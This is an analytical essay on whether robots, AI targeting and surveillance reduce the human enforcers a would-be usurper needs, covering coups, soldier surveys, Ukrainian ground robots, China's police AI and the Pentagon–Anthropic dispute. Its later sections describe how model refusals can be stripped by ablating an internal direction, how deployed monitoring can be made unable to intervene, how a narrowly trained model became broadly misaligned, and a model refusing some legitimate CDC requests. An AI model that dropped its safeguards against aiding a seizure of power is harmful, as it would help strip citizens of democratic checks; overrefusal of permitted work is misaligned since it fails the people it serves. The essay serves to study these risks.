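A ruler who survives the first week may still face mass protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when soldiers or police defected, and large campaigns were more likely to cause defections.

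De Bruin described the Arab uprisings of 2011 in similar terms in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. Governments fell where armies defected, while in countries where armies repressed the protesters, the government survived or the country slid into civil war.

But these comparisons may overstate the effect of defection. Soldiers often change sides because they see that the government is losing, just as officers in the coups Singh studied try to join the winner. In that case, a defection may only hasten a collapse that was coming anyway. The data are also disputed. Chenoweth and Stephan included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so they missed movements that governments crushed before they grew that large. Alexei Anisin (2020) argued that they also overlooked many larger campaigns and credited nonviolence with victories in which crowds had rioted or thrown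 stones.

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since the book appeared. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. No government had robot police then, so governments clearly have other ways to outlast a crowd.

If machines replaced soldiers and police, protesters would have no enforcers to win over. They would still have other kinds of leverage, since many campaigns have succeeded without large defections from the security forces. Strikers can stop the railways, and business owners or officials can abandon a ruler they expect to fall. These methods work as long as the ruler needs railway workers and officials, which could be well after the ruler stops needing soldiers.

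### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025, shortly after President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed American troops about illegal orders. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of the 818 active-duty members surveyed understood their duty to disobey such orders. Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?* reports that 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment.

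The researchers also asked respondents to describe, in their own words, orders they would refuse. Just over 40% gave specific examples, according to Asia Times. By far the most common was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned. Others mentioned torturing prisoners or harming American troops.

These are good answers to a question about atrocities, but a seizure of power may need very few atrocities. An order to guard a parliament building overnight harms nobody, and the soldiers at the door may not know that lawmakers have a right to enter. The researchers themselves point out that troops have no training in fine legal distinctions and that the army conditions them to obey (*4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, Air Force Times, 2025). The law punishes soldiers for following "manifestly unlawful" orders, which a careful plotter would try to avoid giving.

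The average answer also matters less if a leader can choose which soldiers to use. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. If 9% of them would obey any order, that is more than 100,000 people, many times the number Yoon sent out. But they are scattered among colleagues who might refuse, and somebody would have to identify them and move them into the same units without anyone asking why. Some who said they would obey any order may also have meant only that they are good soldiers, not that they would obey literally any order.

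#### Saying and doing

In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question". The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments give good reason for her caution. In them, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When Milgram described the set-up to other people and asked what they would do, all of them said they would stop at some point, but in one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum.

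Milgram also ran a version in which two other people, secretly working for him, refused to go on. Only 4 of 40 volunteers then continued to the end. Nobody could shoot the volunteers for refusing, so the percentages don't carry over to soldiers. But the difference between the two versions fits what happened in Seoul and Moscow, where officers could see or hear that others were hanging back. Soldiers answer surveys alone, so a survey can't measure this effect. It might overstate refusal in a unit where soldiers see everyone else obey, and understate it where they see a respected sergeant refuse.

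Opinions can also shift quickly. In a survey with the polling company YouGov, the same lab asked Americans with military training whether the president alone should decide on using nuclear weapons. Support fell by 10 percentage points during a bombing campaign against Iran, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. Plotters and people seeking reassurance could both be badly mistaken if they relied on last year's survey to judge how soldiers would feel on the night of a coup.

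A more recent poll is less relevant to whether soldiers would refuse orders. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) describes a survey of serving troops, veterans and military families by a progressive veterans' group, in which 49% opposed using the military in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign went ahead anyway. Soldiers often fight in wars they dislike, because an order can be lawful even if the policy behind it is bad. A president who presented a seizure of power as an unpopular but lawful emergency measure might get the same obedience.

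#### Soldiers in Algeria

*Algeria's Uprising* (2019), by Sharan Grewal, Tahir Kilavuz and Robert Kubinec, surveyed soldiers during an actual uprising, whereas the American troops were answering a largely hypothetical question. Huge weekly protests had begun in February 2019 against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's plan to run for a fifth term. The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, and about 1,700 of them said they belonged to the military. Support for the protests was stronger in the lower ranks than among senior officers.

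The division between ranks matters to a seize-first leader because privates would have to carry out the generals' order to fire. But the researchers could not check that everyone who claimed to be a soldier was one. Soldiers willing to answer political questions on Facebook are probably unusual, and some may have hidden their sympathies in case the army was watching.

The soldiers' survey answers were never fully tested, because the army's leaders pushed Bouteflika out in April 2019 and did not order troops to massacre the crowds. Over the following months the authorities arrested activists, and the pandemic emptied the streets in 2020. The generals may have held back partly because they suspected that their soldiers would refuse, a worry they would not have had with robots. If so, the soldiers influenced the outcome without disobeying anyone, and no count of refusals would include them.

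### Rich democracies

Most of this evidence comes from countries quite unlike the United States, Japan or Germany. Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's original dataset took place in Europe, and 4 of those succeeded. Coups have always been far more common in poor countries. Recent ones are concentrated in Africa, where allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers since 2020.

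De Bruin says her book is about traditional coups rather than self-coups, in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. In the Hamilton College interview in November 2020, she said she expected American soldiers to stay out of the dispute over the presidential election because they had absorbed the norm against interfering in politics. A year later she wrote that Trump's efforts to stay in power had shown her the limits of studying the American military separately from those of other countries. She had also taken up a call by the scholar Risa Brooks to connect research on coups with research on the slower erosion of democracy.

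A strong norm against coups makes officers expect each other to refuse, as Forethought argued, so a seize-first attempt should be harder in a rich democracy than the 50% figure suggests. The norm could also make an unexpected success more dangerous, because officers who had never considered what to do after a coup might obey whoever seemed to be in charge. There are too few cases to tell which effect would be larger.

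A country with few past coups could still have one. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that students at the school studied 150 countries over four decades and found that rapid political and economic changes predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. Rapid automation might be such a change, though nothing in those four decades closely resembles it. The coup lists also include almost no cases from the countries most likely to automate their armies first, such as the United States and China.

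## How far armed force has been automated, and whom it obeys

Armies have automated much of the work of finding and destroying targets, and a little of holding a trench. They have hardly begun to automate the tasks a coup requires, such as guarding a parliament, arresting its members and patrolling a city whose residents may oppose the new government. In late 2026, a leader who planned to build automated force before seizing power would still need a lot of people, though many of them could work at screens rather than on the streets.

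### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots are mostly small vehicles that a soldier drives from a distance. They went on more than 100,000 missions between January and 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The August total passed 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2% are combat. If the rest of the army used its robots the same way, about 500 of the August missions involved combat.

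These robots mostly replace soldiers who used to carry water, batteries and ammunition over the last few kilometres under fire. Someone plotting to seize power in a capital would gain little from that, because trucks can deliver supplies all the way to the parliament.

Robots have also taken ground. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of machines, cleared the mines and set up a perimeter. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) reports that no Ukrainian was on the battlefield. *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes a later capture as the first by unmanned systems alone. That conflicts with counting the Lyptsi assault as the first, but units clearly keep trying such attacks. In April 2026, a source in one specialist company told AFP that it had carried out more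 than 100 robot attacks, including some that only destroyed shelters or command posts.

Robots hold ground less often. In the summer of 2025, one robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. Drones watched the area continuously and relayed what they saw to the robot's remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). So people were still defending the intersection, but with a machine in the dangerous position. Livingstone (2026) wrote in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Infantry still fight there, though. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation in which robots broke through enemy lines to clear the way for infantry.

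In a bigger attack in the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe doesn't think the loss matters much, since Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. An army can lose robots and try again. Bidochko describes a rescue that failed with six robots before a seventh brought a trapped soldier home. But plotters usually get one attempt, so a president whose first robots are publicly destroyed outside the legislature has probably lost.

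A person still decides when most of these machines fire, so they aren't automated force. Severini writes that both sides have also fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers. Those drones attack targets but don't guard a gate and decide whom to let through.

Even a remote-controlled robot might change how often people refuse orders. In Milgram's obedience experiments, the share of volunteers who gave the maximum shock fell from about 65% to 40% when the victim was in the same room. The Soviet commandos in 1991 balked after seeing a crowd, and nobody knows whether they would have done so if they had seen it only on a screen. But remote operation also leaves video behind, which could worry a pilot who thinks the coup might fail.

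### How many machines one person can supervise

A ruler who automates force needs far fewer people only if each person can supervise many robots. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, writes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones 97% of the time, and that China then announced that one soldier could control 200. Lacey gives no details of either trial. The Chinese number is an army's claim about itself, and the American percentage probably measures how often the operator could keep up, not how often the drones did the right thing.

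Yoon used 4,749 soldiers and police in his attempt at martial law. If the ratios did hold, and one machine could replace each person, 44 people could supervise all the machines at the American ratio, or 24 at the Chinese one. Covering the whole day in three shifts would take about 130 or 70 people, few enough for a leader to pick personally.

Drones in trials mostly fly, observe and report. One operator can send 110 of them to watch 110 streets because most need no attention at any given moment. During a coup, many drones would be confronting crowds, and too many would need the operator's attention at once.

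The ratios also leave out everyone who isn't an operator. Other people have to charge the batteries, load the guns, repair the damage, keep the radio links working and update the software when an enemy learns to jam it. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that both sides fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables. Severini expects soldiers to move from an army's fighting "tooth" to a "tail" that maintains, refines and trains the machines. People in the tail may, as Berkowitz suggested, find it easier to keep working for a violent ruler. But they could also stop the machines without confronting anybody, for example by not charging the batteries.

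### AI that chooses targets

The Pentagon's Maven system combines intelligence from many sources and finds targets in it. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. American forces could then plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes.

Maven mainly reduces the work of analysts, who used to compare images and reports by hand. Officers still approve strikes, crews still launch the weapons, and engineers still keep the software running. According to Scientific American, Claude could summarize information for the department but couldn't pull a trigger.

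Human approval can mean little, though, when it has to be given quickly. Lacey repeats a report that commanders using Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, sometimes had only 20 seconds to decide on a target. By contrast, Colonel Kim Moon-sang's questions delayed the helicopters in Seoul for about 40 minutes. An officer with 20 seconds can still refuse, but has little time to find out why refusing might be right.

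The rest of the Pentagon is less automated than Maven suggests, so a coup planner who counted only robots would overlook the offices that still work as slowly as before. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that 20 minutes with Claude at home can replace four hours of work on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, argues in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

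### Police robots and the difference between killing and arresting

Police robots have done much less. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot, but officers controlled the robot and set off the charge. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed themselves a week later after public protest. New York's police began testing a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, with officers accompanying it. Chinese police have also taken patrol robots into busy streets alongside officers. Some American police departments send drones to emergency calls, which can save officers a trip, but officers still have to go in person to make an arrest.

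None of these machines arrested anyone. An arrest requires identifying the right person, getting through a door, restraining someone who may be armed or ill, and then locking them up and feeding them.

The closest cases in Ukraine are soldiers surrendering to ground robots. The Lowy Institute describes three Russian soldiers who did so near Lyman in January 2026. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers* reports that another group surrendered to the 3rd Assault Brigade's machines in the Kharkiv region. But these men surrendered because they would otherwise have been killed on the spot. A lawmaker who refuses to leave the chamber is a different problem, because the president may want to avoid killing her in front of the cameras.

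| Task | What machines have done | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a target | Do it routinely in war | Piloting or approving, loading, repairing |
| Taking a trench | Have done it several times | Remote piloting, often followed by infantry |
| Holding a position | Held one intersection for 45 days | Remote firing, surveillance, resupply |
| Taking prisoners | Accepted a few surrenders | Searching, guarding and feeding prisoners |
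| Arresting a suspect | Located and watched suspects | The arrest itself |
| Policing a hostile city | Patrolled and filmed | Nearly everything else |

### Could robots hold a country that rejects its ruler?

Some writers think that a ruler with enough machines could do without popular support. Hill and Gerras (2024), at the US Army War College, argued that authoritarian governments have a special reason to want autonomous weapons, because their own soldiers may one day challenge them. Severini goes further. Citizens have had some hold over their rulers because rulers needed them to fight, and they could dodge the draft, desert or mutiny. He calls draft dodging, desertion and mutiny "solved problems" once robots predominate. If he is right, a ruler whose people hate him could stay in power as long as he kept getting new machines.

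Even Lacey, who expects AI to entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, thinks the losers may refuse to accept defeat and that somebody will then have to hold the ground. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote that bombing a land is never enough to keep it, and that a country must put its young men into the mud. But Fehrenbach was writing about aircraft, so his argument doesn't clearly apply to ground robots like the one that defended the Ukrainian intersection. It is harder to say whether robots could hold as many places as controlling a whole country would require.

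In 1995, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation found that governments facing determined resistance, as in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had used around 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Peaceful places often manage with two or three police officers per 1,000. A city of ten million would therefore need 200,000 people in the first case and perhaps 25,000 in the second. If machines replaced all 200,000, the American supervision ratio would imply about 1,800 operators on every shift, not counting the people who charge the batteries. A ruler without popular acceptance would thus need far more machines, and far more people to look after them, than a ruler who had it.

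Strikers would also keep some leverage until machines could do their jobs. Severini himself doubts that machines can replace people in politics, no matter how many they replace in factories and armies.

The sceptics have the better case about ruling a country after a seizure, at least with the machines of 2026. Their case is weaker for the days of the seizure itself, when a leader needs to control only a few places while most people wait to see what happens. Even then, the robots would have to deal with unarmed people at close range, which is what they do worst.

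### What AI companies tell their models to refuse

A leader who solved all these problems would still need the machines to obey. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should see itself as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs, and it must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

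The absolute ban applies only to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is helping with such an attempt. A request for a duty roster or a list of entrances doesn't look like part of a power grab, so Claude has to rely on judgement in less obvious cases. The constitution is also limited in scope, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

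OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks instructions in a chain of command with OpenAI's own rules at the top. The 2025 versions prohibit uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining participation in civic life, and also prohibit the model from appointing itself an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic likewise prefers that Claude decline to take part, like a conscientious objector, and avoid drastic action on its own initiative.

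That restraint is reasonable, because a model that misread the news might otherwise start a coup while trying to stop one. But it means both companies have designed their models to act roughly like soldiers who neither join a coup nor fight it. A model that only declines could help a plotter who has a more obedient one, just as passive soldiers helped Wagner's mutineers.

#### Which safeguards reach an army

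Published rules for an AI model matter only if they still apply when the model runs on a military network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened to Claude's rules. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that customers agree to.

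In Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, the monitoring software can't intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic can't enforce technically, and Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. So if a general gave Claude Gov an illegal order, only the model's training could make it refuse at that moment.

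Training sometimes makes a model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official said the Pentagon couldn't work with a model that might unexpectedly block certain applications. Customers treat such refusals as faults, but an engineer who removes them may not be able to tell which one would have mattered during a coup.

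Removing a model's refusals is also easier than one might hope. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that suppressing one pattern of internal activity in 13 openly available chat models made them comply with most harmful requests and barely affected their other abilities. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a government would have if it ran an open model on its own computers.

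Tests like this mostly use plainly harmful requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, so they provide little evidence of how a model would respond to an order to keep people out of a building. A more useful test would give the model an ordinary guard's job and vary whether the people at the door are burglars or elected legislators due to vote in ten minutes.

#### Why obedience is uncertain too

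Even so, a plotter might not get perfect obedience. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The training examples contained nothing about politics or violence, but on a set of unrelated questions the model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. A leader who trained military AI to ignore one law might likewise change its behavior in other situations without intending to.

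In the court record, it is undisputed that models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Many weapons don't contain a model of this kind. Software that aims a gun at a moving shape can't tell a legislator from an invader, so it won't refuse orders on constitutional grounds, but it may also shoot the president's supporters.

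A leader who automates force first therefore replaces uncertainty about whether human officers will refuse an order with uncertainty about how machines will respond to one they have never been given.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Refusal can come from the company that makes a model as well as from the model itself. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

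On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. He said the department had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI signed a contract for "all lawful purposes", though it kept its own safeguards.

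The courts have split. On 27 August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials had then urged that court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

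The Pentagon moved work off Claude without waiting for the judges to rule. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had been moved by 10 September, and that the Maven work had been moved months earlier. Users switched to models from OpenAI and xAI.

Suppliers can still refuse, and do so in public, where legislators and other companies hear about it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that a government might meet similar objections inside the firms it turns to next. But Anthropic lost its place in the military by refusing, and the Pentagon faced a few months of inconvenience. Similarly, Google left Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, Palantir took over much of the work, and the programme has since grown from $70 million to $1.5 billion.

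The dispute also shows when a supplier's refusal can work. The government had argued that Anthropic might shut off Claude at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the California court found it undisputed that the company had no access that would let it do this once the government had deployed Claude. A supplier in that position can withhold newer models but can't stop the government from using the one it already has. Withholding newer models matters a lot in a war against a capable enemy, where last year's model may lose, but much less to a ruler whose opponents are unarmed.

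Other suppliers have kept more control. SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over a satellite subscription during the Iran war, and Severini says each drone ended up costing twice as much. He also doubts that a government could solve the problem by nationalising a company such as Anthropic, because many of the staff might leave for a rival. That argument holds only while a rival exists and the government lets staff leave.

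Nobody in this dispute was trying to overthrow a government, and a company that risks a contract over surveillance might behave differently when soldiers come to its offices. Still, the Pentagon has learned not to rely on a single model, which Michael now calls a mistake, and any future usurper could apply the same lesson. A Pentagon official recalled in Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier.

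He is probably right about that, but having several suppliers can make refusal less effective. Suppose three models would each refuse an illegal order nine times in ten, independently. If a leader can use any model that accepts, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% for a single model. If the machines can act only when all three models agree, the chance falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. An army that buys three models as spares can use whichever one accepts. To require all three to agree, somebody has to design the system that way deliberately and accept that it will sometimes block lawful orders too.

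### Dividing command among several people

The same arithmetic applies to human commanders if, as Forethought proposes, several people share control of the machines.

The launch rules for American nuclear missiles are a partial precedent. Two officers have to act together to launch a Minuteman missile, and normally a second crew in another control centre has to agree. But the president alone can order the launch, and the crews are asked to check only that the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. The same arrangement in a robot army would stop a lieutenant from using it without authorization, but it wouldn't stop a president from misusing it.

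The people who share control of the machines need the right to refuse and some independence to stop a president. Suppose any three of five keyholders can release the machines, and each would agree to an illegal request with probability 0.2. The chance that at least three agree is about 6%, compared with 20% for one keyholder. Now suppose the president has appointed all five for their loyalty and each would agree with probability 0.8. The chance rises to 94%, which is worse than the 80% for a single loyalist. The protection that divided command offers therefore depends heavily on who picks the keyholders. It would help if the legislature chose some of them and the courts chose others, and if the president couldn't dismiss any of them on short notice.

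The main military objection to keeping humans in the loop is speed. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Lacey agrees, and thinks even a human who only supervises and sometimes intervenes would be too slow. They may be right about a missile battle, but arresting legislators doesn't require that speed. An army could let its machines defend themselves instantly and still require several signatures before anyone sends them into the capital, changes whose orders they follow or removes a legal restriction from their software. However, a president might try to avoid that requirement by describing the capital as a battlefield.

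Automation can decentralize command. Ukrainian officers told Bidochko's sources that ground robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent without waiting for approval from their superiors. Hill and Gerras note that autonomous weapons appeal to authoritarian governments partly as a means of central control, so these governments are likely to build systems that concentrate command instead.

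In future wars, Lacey expects staff officers to write the commander's intent before the fighting starts, in a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that governs everything the machines do afterwards. The machines won't supply any moral restraint that the document omits. Drafting the document therefore gives officers and lawyers a chance to refuse in advance, by insisting on a rule against using the machines on the country's own legislature, though Lacey doesn't describe it for that reason. They would have to do so years before any coup, and somebody would have to read every page to check that the rule was still there.

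## Whether surveillance reduces the number of enforcers a state needs

Even if a ruler's robots can't arrest anyone, surveillance might let the ruler manage with fewer police by reducing the number of people who need arresting. The evidence on surveillance is better than the evidence on robots, because governments have been buying surveillance technology for decades and economists have measured some of the results.

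Surveillance could reduce a ruler's need for enforcers in three ways. Software could replace people who do the watching, such as the officer who follows a suspect or the clerk who opens letters. It could help the police find organisers early, so that fewer protests happen and the ruler seldom has to send soldiers against crowds. It could also monitor the soldiers and police themselves, so that fewer of them dare to refuse orders. A network of cameras might do one of these things well and be useless for the others.

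### Replacing the watchers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how many people thorough surveillance required when people did nearly all of the work. BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification, puts its full-time staff at just over 91,000 in the late 1980s. The Stasi Records Archive's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS* puts the number of informants at about 189,000 in 1989, or one for roughly every 90 inhabitants. The broadcaster DW reports an earlier estimate of 174,000, so the informant count is approximate. In a country of 16 million, these figures amount to one full-time employee for about every 175 people, and one employee or informant for about every 57.

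Most of these people listened and filed reports, and never arrested anybody. A modern state could get much of the same information from phones. The Stasi also collected more than its analysts could read, a problem that AI has largely removed. But the Stasi also used informants who were close to people it disliked to wreck those people's lives, which a camera can't do.

The best evidence that software replaces human watchers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) linked almost three million government purchasing contracts to records of police hiring and local unrest. A year after a local police department bought facial-recognition AI, it hired significantly fewer officers, and more of the new hires had desk jobs instead of patrol duty. This is what we'd expect if cameras took over some of the patrolling while people still had to interpret the results.

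The finding concerns new hires, though, and the average prefecture (typically home to a few million people) hired only about 59 police a year, so even a large percentage drop would take a long time to shrink the whole force. Departments may also have hired fewer police because spending on software left less money for salaries.

In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, the police force grew greatly as the state introduced surveillance technology. In *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, Zenz (2018) gave the US Congress figures from his and James Leibold's study of police job advertisements. After Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, the government advertised 100,680 security jobs in twelve months, about 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. About 86% of the jobs were for assistant police, who mostly patrolled, ran checkpoints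 and staffed thousands of small new police stations. In the centres of Kashgar and Urumqi, there was a station every 300 to 500 metres.

Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If they worked in three equal shifts, each had about 480 cameras to watch. The city had also divided itself into 6,281 small zones, and an estimated 86,000 people helped manage them, including police, assistants and volunteers. That is dozens of people on the ground for every person watching the cameras, and about one for every 40 of the city's three and a half million inhabitants. This is a higher density than the Stasi's staff and informants combined, though the comparison is rough because Urumqi's figure includes ordinary police and the Stasi's doesn't.

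| Force | People per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Stasi informants, 1989 | 11.8 |
| Stasi full-time staff, late 1980s | 5.7 |
| East German regular police, 1989 | 4.5 |
| Xinjiang police, including assistants, 2017 | 4.8 |
| Police in China as a whole, 2017 | about 2 |

The Xinjiang number is an estimate based on the assumption that the government filled three quarters of the jobs it advertised. It excludes the paramilitary police and the secret services, whose size in Xinjiang nobody outside the government knows for certain.

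After a series of attacks, the government bought surveillance technology and hired people for the same purpose, which was to tighten control greatly. The technology therefore didn't cause all of this hiring, but it did create work. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that collects data on Xinjiang's residents and picks out suspicious ones. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in the south of the region, and officials sent over 15,000 of them to re-education camps. Somebody had to find, transport and guard them. Surveillance can increase the number of enforcers a state needs before reducing it, because a state that watches much more closely finds more people to deal with. The hiring figures end in 2017, so they don't show whether a reduction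 followed.

### Preventing the protests that enforcers would have to face

It is hard to measure whether facial recognition prevents unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison would show more protests in places with more AI, which could make the AI look ineffective even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using changes in the weather. Rain and thunder affect whether people go out to protest, but not what the police bought the year before. They identified weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and checked whether it had less effect in prefectures whose police already had a lot of AI.

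"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 incidents of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from news reports, to test whether police AI reduces protest. Good weather makes protests more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect shrank by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more AI and fewer protests.

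The estimate of a quarter is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly half. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Still, this is probably the best evidence that surveillance reduces how often a government needs its enforcers.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains how surveillance might reduce the number of enforcers a state needs. A dictator usually doesn't know who his determined opponents are, because they have good reason to hide their views. So he buys off everyone with public services, hoping that moderates won't join those opponents in the street. If surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, he can lock them up and spend less on everyone else.

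Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China built in stages across roughly 3,000 counties. The first stage was mainly databases and identity checks. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in spending between the two groups. Counties with the finished system later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly, and the amount they held back from welfare and other services exceeded the increase for security by about 60%.

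For the second stage, which added street cameras, Xu counted political prisoners from 2006 to 2017. The average county detained 0.13 activists a year, and the 660 pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more than other counties. That is close to a doubling, but it adds only about 60 known detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The real number must be higher, since human rights groups don't hear of every case. Even so, the low total suggests that a government that knows whom to arrest may not have to arrest many people.

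Xu found that surveillance raised security budgets, while Beraja and colleagues found that it lowered police hiring. Both findings may be right. Xu's budget figures stop in 2007, when the system mostly produced tips for officers to follow up. For example, when a petitioner on the blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent somebody to stop the journey. Facial recognition came later and could replace some patrols. A budget can also grow without new officers if the existing ones get better pay or more equipment.

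Xu ends by suggesting that if police can stop protests before they grow, rulers should need their armies less and face a lower risk of a military takeover. This would matter a good deal to anyone who has just seized power. The argument is sensible, but Xu's data can't test it because they leave out the army and the armed police.

Prevention may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people in China follow everyday rules more carefully when they know someone may be watching, but that they get used to it and revise their guesses about what they can get away with. In Xu's data, the difference in political prisoners between pilot and other counties had disappeared by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the activists, or the remaining ones may have learned to hide. Xu couldn't tell which, and a ruler would probably have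 the same difficulty.

### China's plans for policing with few people

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants a system that needs very little human participation. China has 700 million surveillance cameras, about one for every two people. Officers in its cities increasingly sit in command centres, where AI sorts the data, searches thousands of cameras for, for example, a person in a green hoodie, and suggests where to send patrols. Weber expects AI to take over much of the commanding too.

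In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a system in which AI programs carry out a city's decisions as well as suggesting them. Wuyishan and Yichang were the first cities to get it. People still set the goals and approve the important decisions. Weber imagines a case in which an officer tells such a system to make sure that a protest doesn't happen again. The system identifies everyone who took part, blocks them from public transport, keeps their cars within a small area and sends their friends messages warning them to stay away. Officials step in only if something unusual comes up.

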